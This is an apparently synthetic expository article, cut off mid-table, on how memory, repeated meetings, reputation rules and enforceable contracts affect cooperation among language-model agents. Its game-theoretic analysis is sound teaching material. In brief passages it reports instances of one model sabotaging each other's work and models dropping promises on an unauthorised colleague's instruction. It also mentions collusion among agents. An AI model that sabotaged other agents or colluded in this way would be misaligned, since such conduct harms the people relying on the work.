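# Memory, Obligation and Reputation in Cooperation Among AI Agents: Lasting Societies Compared with Disposable Swarms

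## Lasting agents, disposable agents and the problem of cooperation

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps on someone's behalf. It searches, writes and runs code, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Agents have begun to deal with one another as well as with people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and one pays the other to give way. Whether such a deal succeeds depends partly on how the agents behave and partly on their circumstances: whether either will still exist next week under the same name, whether it will have any record of the deal, and whether anyone can make it keep its word.

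Operators can arrange those circumstances in very different ways. A disposable swarm consists of many short-lived agent instances with no lasting identity and no relationship to one another. An agent society is a population of agents that persist, meet again, remember, and are held responsible for their actions and promises. These are extremes, and many real systems fall between them.

### What an agent consists of

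An agent is built around a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights in training and then freezes them, so ordinary use doesn't change them. The model's only other information is the text in its context window, which is limited in size and holds the instructions (the prompt), the conversation so far and the output of any tools the model has called. Ordinary software around the model runs the tools, orders the steps and may keep files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and argues that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing it while the model stayed the same.

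The model itself retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for programmers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the calling program has to send the full conversation again with every request. (An optional feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.) According to the manual, the earlier replies in that conversation need not have come from Claude, since the programmer can write them. An agent's apparent memory of its own conduct is therefore whatever transcript its operator supplied, whether or not it is true. An agent that carries nothing from one interaction to the next is called stateless. *Memory as Asset* (2026) reports that the early agent programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI largely worked this way.

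Continuity therefore has to come from somewhere else. *Agent Memory* (2026) distinguishes knowledge in the weights, history kept whole in the context window, and external memory, from which the system retrieves only what is relevant to the current request. Long histories do not fit in the window, so "agent memory" usually means the external kind. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop of writing, managing and reading. The agent can act on a past event only if someone or something recorded the event, kept the record and retrieved it at the right moment.

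The notebook is also easy to move from one agent to another. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers at The Memory Company gave frozen models a store of plain-language rules distilled from earlier episodes. Success rates rose as the store filled, while those of the same models without it stayed flat. When Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each read the store that the other had built, both beat their own no-memory baselines. If an operator can replace the model and keep the notes, or copy the notes into ten new agents, it is not obvious what "the same agent" refers to. For cooperation, it refers in practice to whatever other parties can recognise and penalise, which will often be only an account name.

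An agent can keep the same name without keeping any memory of its earlier work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, hands side tasks to subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as an isolated instance that takes a task, does the work and returns only the result. A user can name a subagent "code-reviewer" and call on it every day, but the name belongs to a file of instructions. Anthropic's developer guide explains that each subagent's conversation starts fresh unless it is a fork, meaning a branch of the existing conversation, so a reviewer called on Tuesday has no memory of Monday's review by default. To change that, the user has to switch on an optional setting, which Anthropic says gives the subagent a directory that survives across conversations. The opening portion of the directory's main notes file is loaded into the subagent's instructions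 at each start.

### Buying from a stranger and from a seller with a record

Suppose an assistant agent needs a long manual translated into a language that neither it nor its user can check. A translation agent offers to do the job for a fee paid in advance. Careful work takes more computing than careless work, but the fee is the same for both.

If the seller is a fresh instance that disappears on delivery, nothing that happens afterwards can affect it. The buyer will discover the errors too late and will have nobody to complain to. Suppose instead that the seller has traded under one name for a year, on a site where buyers post what they later found. Careless work saves the same amount of computing, but it now puts next month's orders at risk. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats that expected business as a form of capital. The seller weighs the value of keeping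 it against what it could gain by cheating once and starting again. The capital's value depends on the length of the record as well as the score, since five good reviews are weaker evidence than five thousand. It also depends on how easily the seller can get a new name. A seller that can cheat, drop its bad reputation and return easily as a newcomer, known as whitewashing, loses much less from a bad review, unless building up a new record is slow.

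The record helps the buyer choose among sellers and gives the seller a reason to behave well. It helps buyers choose even if the seller is a fixed program that never responds to incentives, because buyers drift away from bad programs. It improves the seller's behavior only if the seller, or the person who controls it, anticipates losing buyers and acts on that. With human traders the two effects usually occur together. With language-model agents one may well occur without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

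### The dilemma

The translation example is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents agree to proofread each other's work tonight, and each must decide whether to do it properly before seeing what the other did. An agent cooperates if it does the proofreading and defects if it skips it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

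| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use exactly these payoffs to test language models, and point out a simpler way to read them: cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Game theorists call this version a donation game. To recover the table, let each agent start with 1 unit. Write h = 1 if the agent helps and h = 0 if it does not, and h′ for the other agent's choice in the same way. Then

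payoff = 1 − h + 2h′.

If both help, each gets 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If neither helps, each keeps its 1. If only one helps, it ends with 0 and the other ends with 3. The starting unit raises every outcome equally, so it doesn't affect what either agent should do.

In the formula, an agent's own help enters only with a minus sign. Helping leaves an agent 1 worse off than not helping, whatever the other agent does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. This holds even when the agent is unsure what the other will do. If the other agent helps with probability p, helping yields 2p on average and defecting yields 1 + 2p. Two agents who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both helped.

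In a single meeting, an agent gains 1 by defecting even when it is certain of its partner's help. A lack of trust therefore doesn't fully explain the problem, and better information about the partner won't solve it. To remove the incentive to defect, either the payoffs must change or the way others treat an agent later must depend on what it does now.

The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the players care about; an agent that valued its partner's payoff as much as its own would help. It also assumes that neither player's choice is evidence about the other's, which seems less safe for AI agents than for people. Two instances of one model given the same prompt may nearly always make the same choice. Only the outcomes (2, 2) and (1, 1) would then be realistic, and an agent that reasoned from this fact would have grounds to help, though philosophers disagree about whether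 this reasoning is sound. Such reasoning does not seem to lead current models to cooperate. With no added mechanism, all six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout, large and small, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

One could instead train or instruct agents to be generous. Tewolde and colleagues object that this works only if every user and developer chooses to do it, and that optimising agents on one-off dilemmas tends to push them back towards defection. They propose leaving the agents selfish and changing the situation around them.

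### When a shared goal is enough

Many swarms never face this problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In conflict, such as mutual defection, agents whose goals only partly overlap end up with one outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.

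In their example of miscoordination, two models drive on the same road. The researchers trained one on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither had anything to gain from blocking the ambulance. A shared rule would have fixed the problem. So would a single message, since an agent with the same goal has no reason to lie about which way it will turn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other agent can learn nothing from such a message, because an agent that intends to defect also does best by announcing that it will cooperate.

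A company that splits a large search among a hundred subagents mostly has a coordination problem. It needs a sensible division of the work and a way to merge the results, and a reputation system would add overhead for no obvious benefit. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another, whereas conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because they also get better at pursuing selfish advantage. The risk of conflict depends on whether the agents have the same goals, and using the same model does not ensure that they do. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), instances of one model with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work.

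### Four additions

Where goals do conflict, four easily confused things separate the society from the swarm. Memory is an agent's own store of past events. Repeated meeting means the same parties face each other again. Theorists usually model it with a continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the present one. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches parties who did not witness it, through a central record or gossip among the agents. An enforceable commitment is a promise that a third party or a program will enforce, by carrying it out or penalising a breach, whatever the promiser later prefers.

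Repeated interaction, memory, reputation and enforcement can each exist without the others. If the same two stateless proofreaders are paired for a hundred nights and shown no transcript, they play the one-shot game a hundred times, because neither can respond to what happened the night before. An agent with perfect notes on a partner it will never see again has memory, but no future dealings with that partner in which to use it. A stateless seller can still have a reputation, because the buyers keep the record. It will lose orders over a job it can't remember, and its conduct will adjust only if its owner or its harness feeds the record back to it. Two strangers who will forget each other within the hour can safely trade a translation for payment if a program holds the payment and releases it on delivery, provided the program can tell a good translation from a bad one.

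They also support different kinds of cooperation. Memory and repeated meeting together allow direct reciprocity, helping those who have helped you. Reputation allows indirect reciprocity, helping those who are known to have helped others. Commitment requires neither kind of reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions in their experiments. One arrangement has players meet the same partner repeatedly, another gives them new partners who come with a record, and two use commitment, through either contracts that move payoffs between the parties or mediators that act for those who delegate to them. In the repeated-play arrangement, players are also shown the past rounds, so comparisons using it cannot separate the effect of memory from that of repeated meeting.

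These mechanisms also have different weaknesses. Notes can be wrong, or someone can tamper with them. Repeated play stops encouraging cooperation once the players know which round is the last. Reputation is less reliable when agents can easily take new names. Hammond and colleagues suspect that agents will earn little trust by default if their deployers can easily create and destroy them, and propose unique agent identifiers as a foundation for reputation systems. Commitment works as well for threats as for promises. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment.

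Cooperative AI, the field that studies these questions, looks for ways to build AI systems that help solve cooperation problems among people, among AI agents, or between the two. It goes back to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which simple programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Later researchers studied agents that learn by trial and error and, more recently, language models. Some cooperation is unwelcome, such as when sellers agree to keep prices high, and Hammond and colleagues count such collusion as a failure in its own right.

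In its August 2026 account of experiments with groups of agents, Anthropic observes that human trust relies on institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which change people's incentives without making anyone a better judge of truth. Agents, by contrast, enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and "no colleague who remembers them". This implies that agents would deal better with one another if someone supplied these missing supports. That may be true, but researchers need to test each addition separately, and on agents that, as Anthropic also notes, their owners can fork or repurpose at will.

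## What repeated meetings and reputation can sustain in theory

Suppose the two agents in the proofreading game meet again with probability δ after every round, and each can see what the other did before. An agent that skips the work still gains 1 tonight, but it may now lose the other's help on later nights. Game theorists have worked out when the risk of losing help is enough to make a selfish agent cooperate, first for pairs that keep meeting and then for strangers who know each other only by reputation.

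### Meeting the same partner again

An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. An agent playing grim trigger cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects for good. Both strategies require the agent to recognise its partner, but neither needs much memory. Tit-for-tat uses only the previous round, and grim trigger uses only whether anyone has ever defected.

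Take an agent whose partner plays grim trigger. If the agent always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round that takes place. The second round happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so its expected total is

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If it defects at once, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, because both agents then defect:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, where a pair plays five rounds on average, cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperating yields about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so a selfish agent defects. For any donation game in which helping costs c and gives the other player b, the same steps give the condition δ ≥ c/b.

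Tit-for-tat has the same threshold. At δ = 0.8, an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner gets 10 if it always cooperates, 9.4 if it defects once and then cooperates again, and 7 if it always defects. But suppose that both agents play tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake. Tit-for-tat tells the injured agent to defect in return, after which the two take turns exploiting each other. The injured agent can expect 3/(1 − δ²), or about 8.3, if it retaliates, and 10 if it keeps cooperating. A selfish agent would keep cooperating, so tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is not quite credible.

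A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect if this also holds after every possible history, including one that contains a mistake. At δ = 0.8, two tit-for-tat players are in an equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect. Two grim-trigger players are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because an agent whose partner will defect forever can do no better than defect too. However, a single mistake permanently ends cooperation between grim-trigger players.

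Biologists instead ask whether a strategy can spread through a population and then resist invasion by other strategies. In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton concluded from a model and a computer tournament that reciprocity can do both, even if it starts among agents that do not cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can also be an equilibrium when agents see only the last *k* rounds, provided that *k* and δ are large enough, though they do not show that the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. In their proof, they count only the punishment in the *k* rounds after a defection. In the running game with δ = 0.8 and *k* = 3, a defector loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95, which is more than the 1 it gained.

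*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) states the general result, the folk theorem, for patient players who all see every action. Repeated play can then sustain essentially any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the running game, an agent can always secure 1 by defecting, so repeated play can sustain mutual cooperation. It can also sustain an arrangement in which one agent helps every night and the other helps two nights in three, for average payoffs of 1.33 and 2.33 respectively.

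The theorem therefore does not guarantee a fair outcome or any particular one. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* describes a community with one "king" and many "serfs", in which the threat of punishment by the whole community lets the king get more than it could from any one-to-one relationship. In the paper's example, no serf gains by rebelling when δ is at least 0.9.

### Known endings and self-sustaining defection

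All of this depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last. If two agents know they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Each can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing it does then will change round ten, it has no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that in a whole population, too, defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium if the number of rounds is fixed and known, even when everyone sees everything. A subagent that knows its job consists of five exchanges with another agent faces the same problem, however good its notes are.

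An uncertain ending makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If an agent's partner always defects, each act of help lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and brings nothing back, whatever the value of δ. Constant defection by both agents is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this remains true under all four arrangements they study, including contracts and mediators. Something outside the theory, such as training, instructions or a shared convention, has to lead the agents to the better equilibrium. Wolitzky raises the possibility that this is harder in larger groups, but knows of no work on repeated games that settles the question.

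### Reputation among strangers

In a large market the same two agents may never meet again, but indirect reciprocity can still give an agent a reason to help if later partners learn what it did. Theorists usually model this as a series of encounters in which a donor can give up c to help a recipient, who then gains b.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the best-known scheme, image scoring, in 1998. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) describes it as a score that goes up by one each time an agent helps and down by one each time it does not. Donors help recipients whose scores are high enough. Many later models reduce the score to two labels, "good" for an agent that helped last time and "bad" for one that refused.

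How widely must reputations be known? Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors help anyone they do not know to be bad. An agent that always helps pays c and receives b per pair of encounters, once in each role. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but still receives b whenever the donor has not heard about it, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Helping pays better if

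b − c > (1 − *q*)b, which simplifies to *q* > c/b.

In the running example, helpers do better than defectors only if donors know more than half of their recipients' reputations. If donors know 80 per cent, helpers average 2 units and defectors 1.4, including the unit each player starts with. If donors know only 30 per cent, defectors average 2.4 and do better than helpers.

This calculation assumes that another round will follow. If another round follows only with probability δ, an agent that refuses to help saves c now and loses b in the next round with probability δ*q*, so the condition becomes δ*q* ≥ c/b. At δ = 0.8, the required *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so records must be more reliable when another round is less likely.

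*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) compares the condition on *q* to Hamilton's rule, the biological principle that natural selection favors helping kin if relatedness exceeds c/b. But the condition does not carry over to every model. In that paper's model, reputation and help vary by degrees. After small departures from full cooperation, incomplete observation mainly affects how the population settles down, not whether cooperation is stable. Stability depends more on how strongly reputations respond to conduct and how strongly help responds to reputations. If either response is weak, helping must produce a larger benefit relative to its cost for cooperation to be stable.

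Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, note that earlier models allowed for donors who did not know a recipient's reputation but overlooked observers who did not know it. Such observers may be unable to tell whether a refusal to help was deserved, a distinction that image scoring also fails to make.

### Why punishers need protection

Suppose agent B has cheated and agent A, a reliable helper, refuses to help it. Image scoring then gives A a bad label, so agent C refuses to help A and gets a bad label too. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) describes a bad image under this scheme as contagious. It spreads because the score records only what the donor did. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) likewise explains that image scoring cannot distinguish punishing a bad recipient from exploiting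 a good one.

Image scoring also gives a selfish A reason to help B, even though B is a cheat. With δ = 0.8 and *q* = 1, A saves 1 now by refusing B but loses an expected 1.6 in the next round. In general, donors gain by helping good recipients when δ*q* > c/b, and under image scoring the same condition makes it profitable to help bad ones. Once donors help everyone, players lose nothing by cheating.

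The economist Robert Sugden had already described a remedy in 1986, called standing, in which an agent loses its good standing only by refusing to help a recipient in good standing. The table gives the label a donor receives under image scoring and under three rules that take the recipient into account.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Conditional scoring |
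|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | unchanged |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | unchanged |

Under the last three rules, A can refuse B, save 1 and keep its good reputation, so a selfish agent will now carry out the threat against B. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes conditional scoring, which is meant to give the same protection with less mental effort. Observers score donors as usual when the recipient is good and otherwise make no judgement.

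Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for such rules in papers from 2004 and 2006. An observer can consider the donor's label, the recipient's label and the donor's action, which makes eight possible situations. Each can be judged good or bad, so there are 2⁸ ways of judging. A donor that looks at its own label and the recipient's faces four situations, so there are 2⁴ ways of acting. Of the 4,096 combinations of judging and acting, eight keep cooperation evolutionarily stable against every other way of acting, and these are known as the "leading eight". In all of them, a good donor that refuses to help a bad recipient stays good. Of the eight, only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's previous label.

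The better rules require more detailed records, because an observer judging A's refusal to cooperate with B must know whether B had a bad label at the time. That label depends in turn on whom B had refused and what labels those partners had, and so on back through the history. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can support subgame-perfect cooperation under a strict form of standing, in which a bad label is permanent. Their proof requires an unlimited history that includes the past partners of past partners. With a record of only the partner's own past rounds, they obtain an equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect, because the threat of punishment need not be credible.

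A trusted registry could spare agents this reconstruction by keeping a current label for each one. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if its members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that change systematically.

A stable rule may still be hard to learn. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed learning programs in populations that assigned reputations by simple standing or stern judging. Programs using standard learning methods came to give everyone the same response, because the effects of an action reached the learner only through strangers' later decisions. A method that traced those effects explicitly reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Agents that fail to cooperate under a sound reputation rule may therefore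 not have learned how their conduct affects the way others later treat them.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else, as if a central authority published it. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that without such an authority, observers may see different interactions or misread the same one, and a disagreement about one agent changes how they interpret later interactions.

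Suppose X correctly believes that B is bad, while Y believes that B is good. A refuses to help B. Under simple standing, X approves of A, but Y now considers A bad. When Y later refuses to help A, X sees Y refuse a good agent and considers Y bad. Y's mistake about B has damaged the reputations of both A and Y, although each acted correctly given its own beliefs. Image scoring is less exposed to this problem because two observers who correctly see the same refusal will judge it the same way, whatever they think of the recipient. Simple standing uses the recipient's reputation to protect justified punishment, which gives observers more to disagree about.

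In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues found that most of the leading eight rules stop being stable when observers judge privately and make errors of perception. Even when one of the eight does take hold, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, the rules differ in how quickly a population recovers from a single disagreement, depending mainly on how observers rate a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Simple standing and stern judging give that donor opposite ratings.

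For AI agents, this makes a shared record more valuable than many private records with the same contents. Even if the shared record is wrong, its readers will all have the same wrong information.

### How many others must find out

Zhu and colleagues study the role of information in a population of selfish agents, as groundwork for experiments with gossiping language models. In their game, agents alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. Their discount factor γ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later, plays the same mathematical role as δ. Their four propositions concern subgame-perfect equilibria.

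| Number of rounds | Who learns what the donor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | Everyone | Only universal defection |
| Endless | Only the donor and the recipient | Only universal defection |
| Endless | Everyone | Cooperation possible if γ ≥ c/b |
| Endless | The pair, and others through the recipient's public message | Cooperation possible if γ ≥ c/b |

When everyone sees every action, the strategy is a severe form of grim trigger, in which any defection ends cooperation for the whole population. A donor that cooperates loses c now, gains b in the next round, and continues to alternate between the two. Its total is (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), compared with 0 for a donor that defects. In the running game with γ = 0.8, cooperating is worth about 1.67.

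The gossip proposition depends on recipients telling the truth. In the proof, a recipient's report does not affect its later payoffs, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest. A small bribe, or even the effort of writing a message, could therefore change its behaviour.

The proof also omits the case in which a donor with a clean record meets a known cheat. Donors in the proof refuse any recipient with a reported defection, and recipients report every refusal. A donor that refuses the cheat will therefore get a bad record and receive nothing from then on, while one that helps can expect 1.67. The donor does better by helping, contrary to the strategy, and image scoring fails for the same reason. The severe rule from the public case would not solve this, because a cheated recipient would rather stay silent than end cooperation for everybody, including itself. Judging each refusal by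 the recipient's standing at the time would solve it, and the public messages contain enough information to do so. The proposition is therefore probably sound, but it seems to need a richer norm than the one in the proof.

### Contagion among anonymous agents

The result for private information, where only the donor and the recipient know what happened, looks hard to reconcile with older work. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience. In the model, which Pei (2023) sets out in *Lecture 16*, members of a fixed population play a Prisoner's Dilemma in new random pairs each period. They cannot recognise one another and see only their own games. Each cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the population and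 eventually reaches the agent who started it.

Four agents play the running game at δ = 0.8, and agent A defects against B and keeps defecting. In the next round, A meets B again with probability 1/3, and both defect. Otherwise A exploits a third agent while B infects the fourth, and from then on everyone defects. A can expect about 8.5 in total, less than the 10 it would get by cooperating, so the threat works. With 100 agents, defection takes so long to spread back to A that A can expect roughly 12, so it does better by defecting. Wolitzky explains that for any fixed δ, the threat fails once the population is large enough. But infections grow exponentially, so for the threat to work, agents only have to expect a number of rounds that is large compared with the logarithm of the population, not the population itself.

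Two assumptions explain why Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. First, their proof takes other agents' strategies to depend only on public information, so a cheated recipient does not pass its bad experience on. Kandori's model relies entirely on agents passing it on. Second, no pair of agents meets twice. In a population of 100, an agent would run out of new partners after 99 rounds and the game would have a known end, so endless play requires an endless supply of strangers. With random pairing in an endless population, an infection has practically no chance of getting back to the agent that started it. Kandori's theorem therefore suits a small, closed group of lasting agents, even nameless ones, while the proposition of Zhu and colleagues suits a disposable swarm.

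Contagion raises the problem of credible punishment again. An agent that meets the first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, since this slows the spread of defection and keeps its future partners cooperative. Pei explains that agents will still follow Kandori's strategy if they lose enough by cooperating with a defector, relative to the gain from defecting and the size of the population. As the population grows, the required loss becomes implausibly large.

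Glenn Ellison removed this restriction in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In his first construction, all players see a random number after each period, and for some values they return to cooperation together. These occasional amnesties make the punishment milder. Ellison sets their frequency so that a player is just indifferent about being the first to defect. Once defection has begun to spread, one more defector makes less difference, so a player who has encountered it does better by defecting too. Sufficiently patient players do not need the random number if they treat the periods as several interleaved games, so that a defection in one game does not affect the others. The construction with amnesties also still works when players make small, independent mistakes.

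Cooperation in a large anonymous population does not survive a few agents that always defect. Wolitzky reports a theorem from joint work with Takuo Sugaya in which each player has a small, independent chance of being such an agent. If the population is large enough, average payoffs fall close to those of universal defection, however patient the other players are. This happens because any player can imitate the permanent defectors, and one more defector hardly changes what anybody sees. A population of AI agents that includes some faulty or malicious programs would easily meet this condition.

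Contagion also works poorly for some transactions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against the next partner brings an immediate gain, but a buyer who has received one careless translation gains nothing by boycotting the next translator, who is probably honest. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) extends community enforcement to such exchanges by adding an initial trust-building phase. Players don't punish deviations in that phase until it ends. By then, a cheated buyer can believe that many others have been cheated too, and that one more boycott will make little difference to how far cooperation breaks down.

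If agents can recognise each other and each pair meets often, every pair can run its own grim trigger and ignore the rest of the population. But Wolitzky reports that if each pair meets only rarely, a small share of permanent defectors is again enough to destroy cooperation. Each round, an agent learns only what its current partner did. Keeping track of everyone would take a number of rounds proportional to the population, and by then any reward or punishment would come too late to matter.

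Gossip solves this problem by conveying more information per meeting. If partners can tell each other what they think of every other agent before they play, a folk theorem again holds and the number of rounds needed again depends only on the logarithm of the population. This requires each name to keep referring to the same agent, which is hard to ensure where new identities are easy to create.

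## What enforceable commitments add in theory

A promise that a third party enforces can work even when agents have no lasting names and do not expect to deal with each other again. If a program will fine an agent tonight for skipping the proofreading, the agent has a reason to do the work even if it will not exist tomorrow.

### What one agent owes another

Early AI research treated a commitment as internal to a single agent, such as its resolve to stick to a plan. Researchers working on multi-agent systems needed to describe a commitment as a relationship between two parties. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Munindar Singh (1999) writes this relationship as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about the condition p. Both belong to a group G, which applies its rules to them and settles their disputes.

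Most promises also have a condition. Singh's course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), give the example C(Buyer, Seller, goods, pay), in which the buyer commits to pay if the seller delivers the goods. (This notation leaves out the group.) The commitment is conditional until delivery, when it becomes "detached", meaning that the buyer owes the money unconditionally. The buyer satisfies the commitment by paying and violates it by never paying.

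Singh's 1999 paper lists six things that can happen to a commitment and who has the power to bring each about.

| Operation | Effect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins | The debtor |
| Discharge | The promised condition comes true | The debtor, by acting |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | The debtor no longer has to perform | The creditor or the group |
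| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh credits the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi with arguing that such relationships cannot be reduced to what the parties believe or intend. An agent can therefore owe something it has forgotten. This suits language-model agents, since a new instance may have no trace of what an earlier one promised. Singh also allows a named group to be a debtor and keep its identity as its members change. A company could therefore owe a translation even if every instance working on it lasts only ten minutes.

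Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether current models keep track of who has the power to release a promise. In scripted office chats, an assistant promised a colleague (the creditor) to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final, and someone then cancelled the request. With no stated policy on who may cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague other than the creditor directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent, although that colleague had no power to release it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69 per cent of runs it carried out the task after the creditor had cancelled it, often having acknowledged the cancellation a few turns earlier.

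Telling the models that only the creditor or a delegate can release a promise reduced the first mistake but not the second. A ledger in which the agent recorded its own commitments eliminated the second in four of five models. An agent needs to know both the rule and the current state of the promise, and a good memory supplies only the current state.

### A contract in the running game

Singh's definitions determine when an agent has broken a commitment, but they do not give the agent a reason to keep its commitments. In his example, a seller on eBay commits to shipping goods, and eBay might penalise a seller who fails to ship them. Without such a penalty, an agent that has promised to proofread still gains 1 by skipping the work, unless others hear of the breach and refuse to help later, in which case reputation provides the incentive.

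Suppose instead that both agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects must pay 2 to the other, and a program collects the money. If only one defects, it gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the two payments cancel out.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1, whatever the other agent does. In the notation used earlier, where h is 1 for an agent that helps and 0 for one that does not,

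payoff = 1 − h + 2h′ − 2(1 − h) + 2(1 − h′) = 1 + h.

The other agent's choice, h′, has disappeared from the formula. The payment of 2 equals the benefit that a defector withholds, so it fully compensates the partner. A smaller payment would still produce cooperation. With a payment of F,

payoff = 1 + (F − 1)h + (2 − F)h′,

and cooperation is dominant whenever F is greater than 1. At F = 1.5, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 1.5. That is less than the 2 it hoped for, but still more than the 1 it would get by defecting.

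This calculation does not depend on the continuation probability δ. The contract works in a single round between strangers who will remember nothing, and also in a series of exactly ten rounds, where backward induction would otherwise lead to defection from the start. Enforcement can thus replace memory between the parties, although someone, who can be the enforcer, must still remember the contract until it is settled.

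The enforcer must also be able to tell what the agents did. Suppose it penalises a defector with probability r and wrongly penalises a cooperator with probability e. Defecting then raises an agent's expected payment by (r − e)F, which must exceed the 1 it saves, so

F > 1/(r − e).

If the enforcer catches 60 per cent of defectors (r) and wrongly penalises 10 per cent of cooperators (e), the payment has to be more than 2. If it cannot distinguish careful from careless work at all, r equals e and no payment is large enough. A program can easily check that a translation was delivered, but its quality is much harder to check.

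Finally, the agent must have something to lose. An agent that owns only 0.5 will still skip the work to save 1, whatever penalty the contract sets. A disposable instance normally owns nothing, so its operator would have to put up a deposit before the job begins and leave it in place until the enforcer has checked the work. The deposit gives the operator a reason to run careful agents, though it may not affect the instance's own choices.

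### Letting a mediator act

A mediator, which needs no deposit, publishes a plan, and each agent then either delegates its decision to the mediator or acts for itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied how a mediator can make cooperation stable even when several players might deviate together.

In the running game, the mediator could announce that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table gives the payoff to one agent.

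| This agent | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
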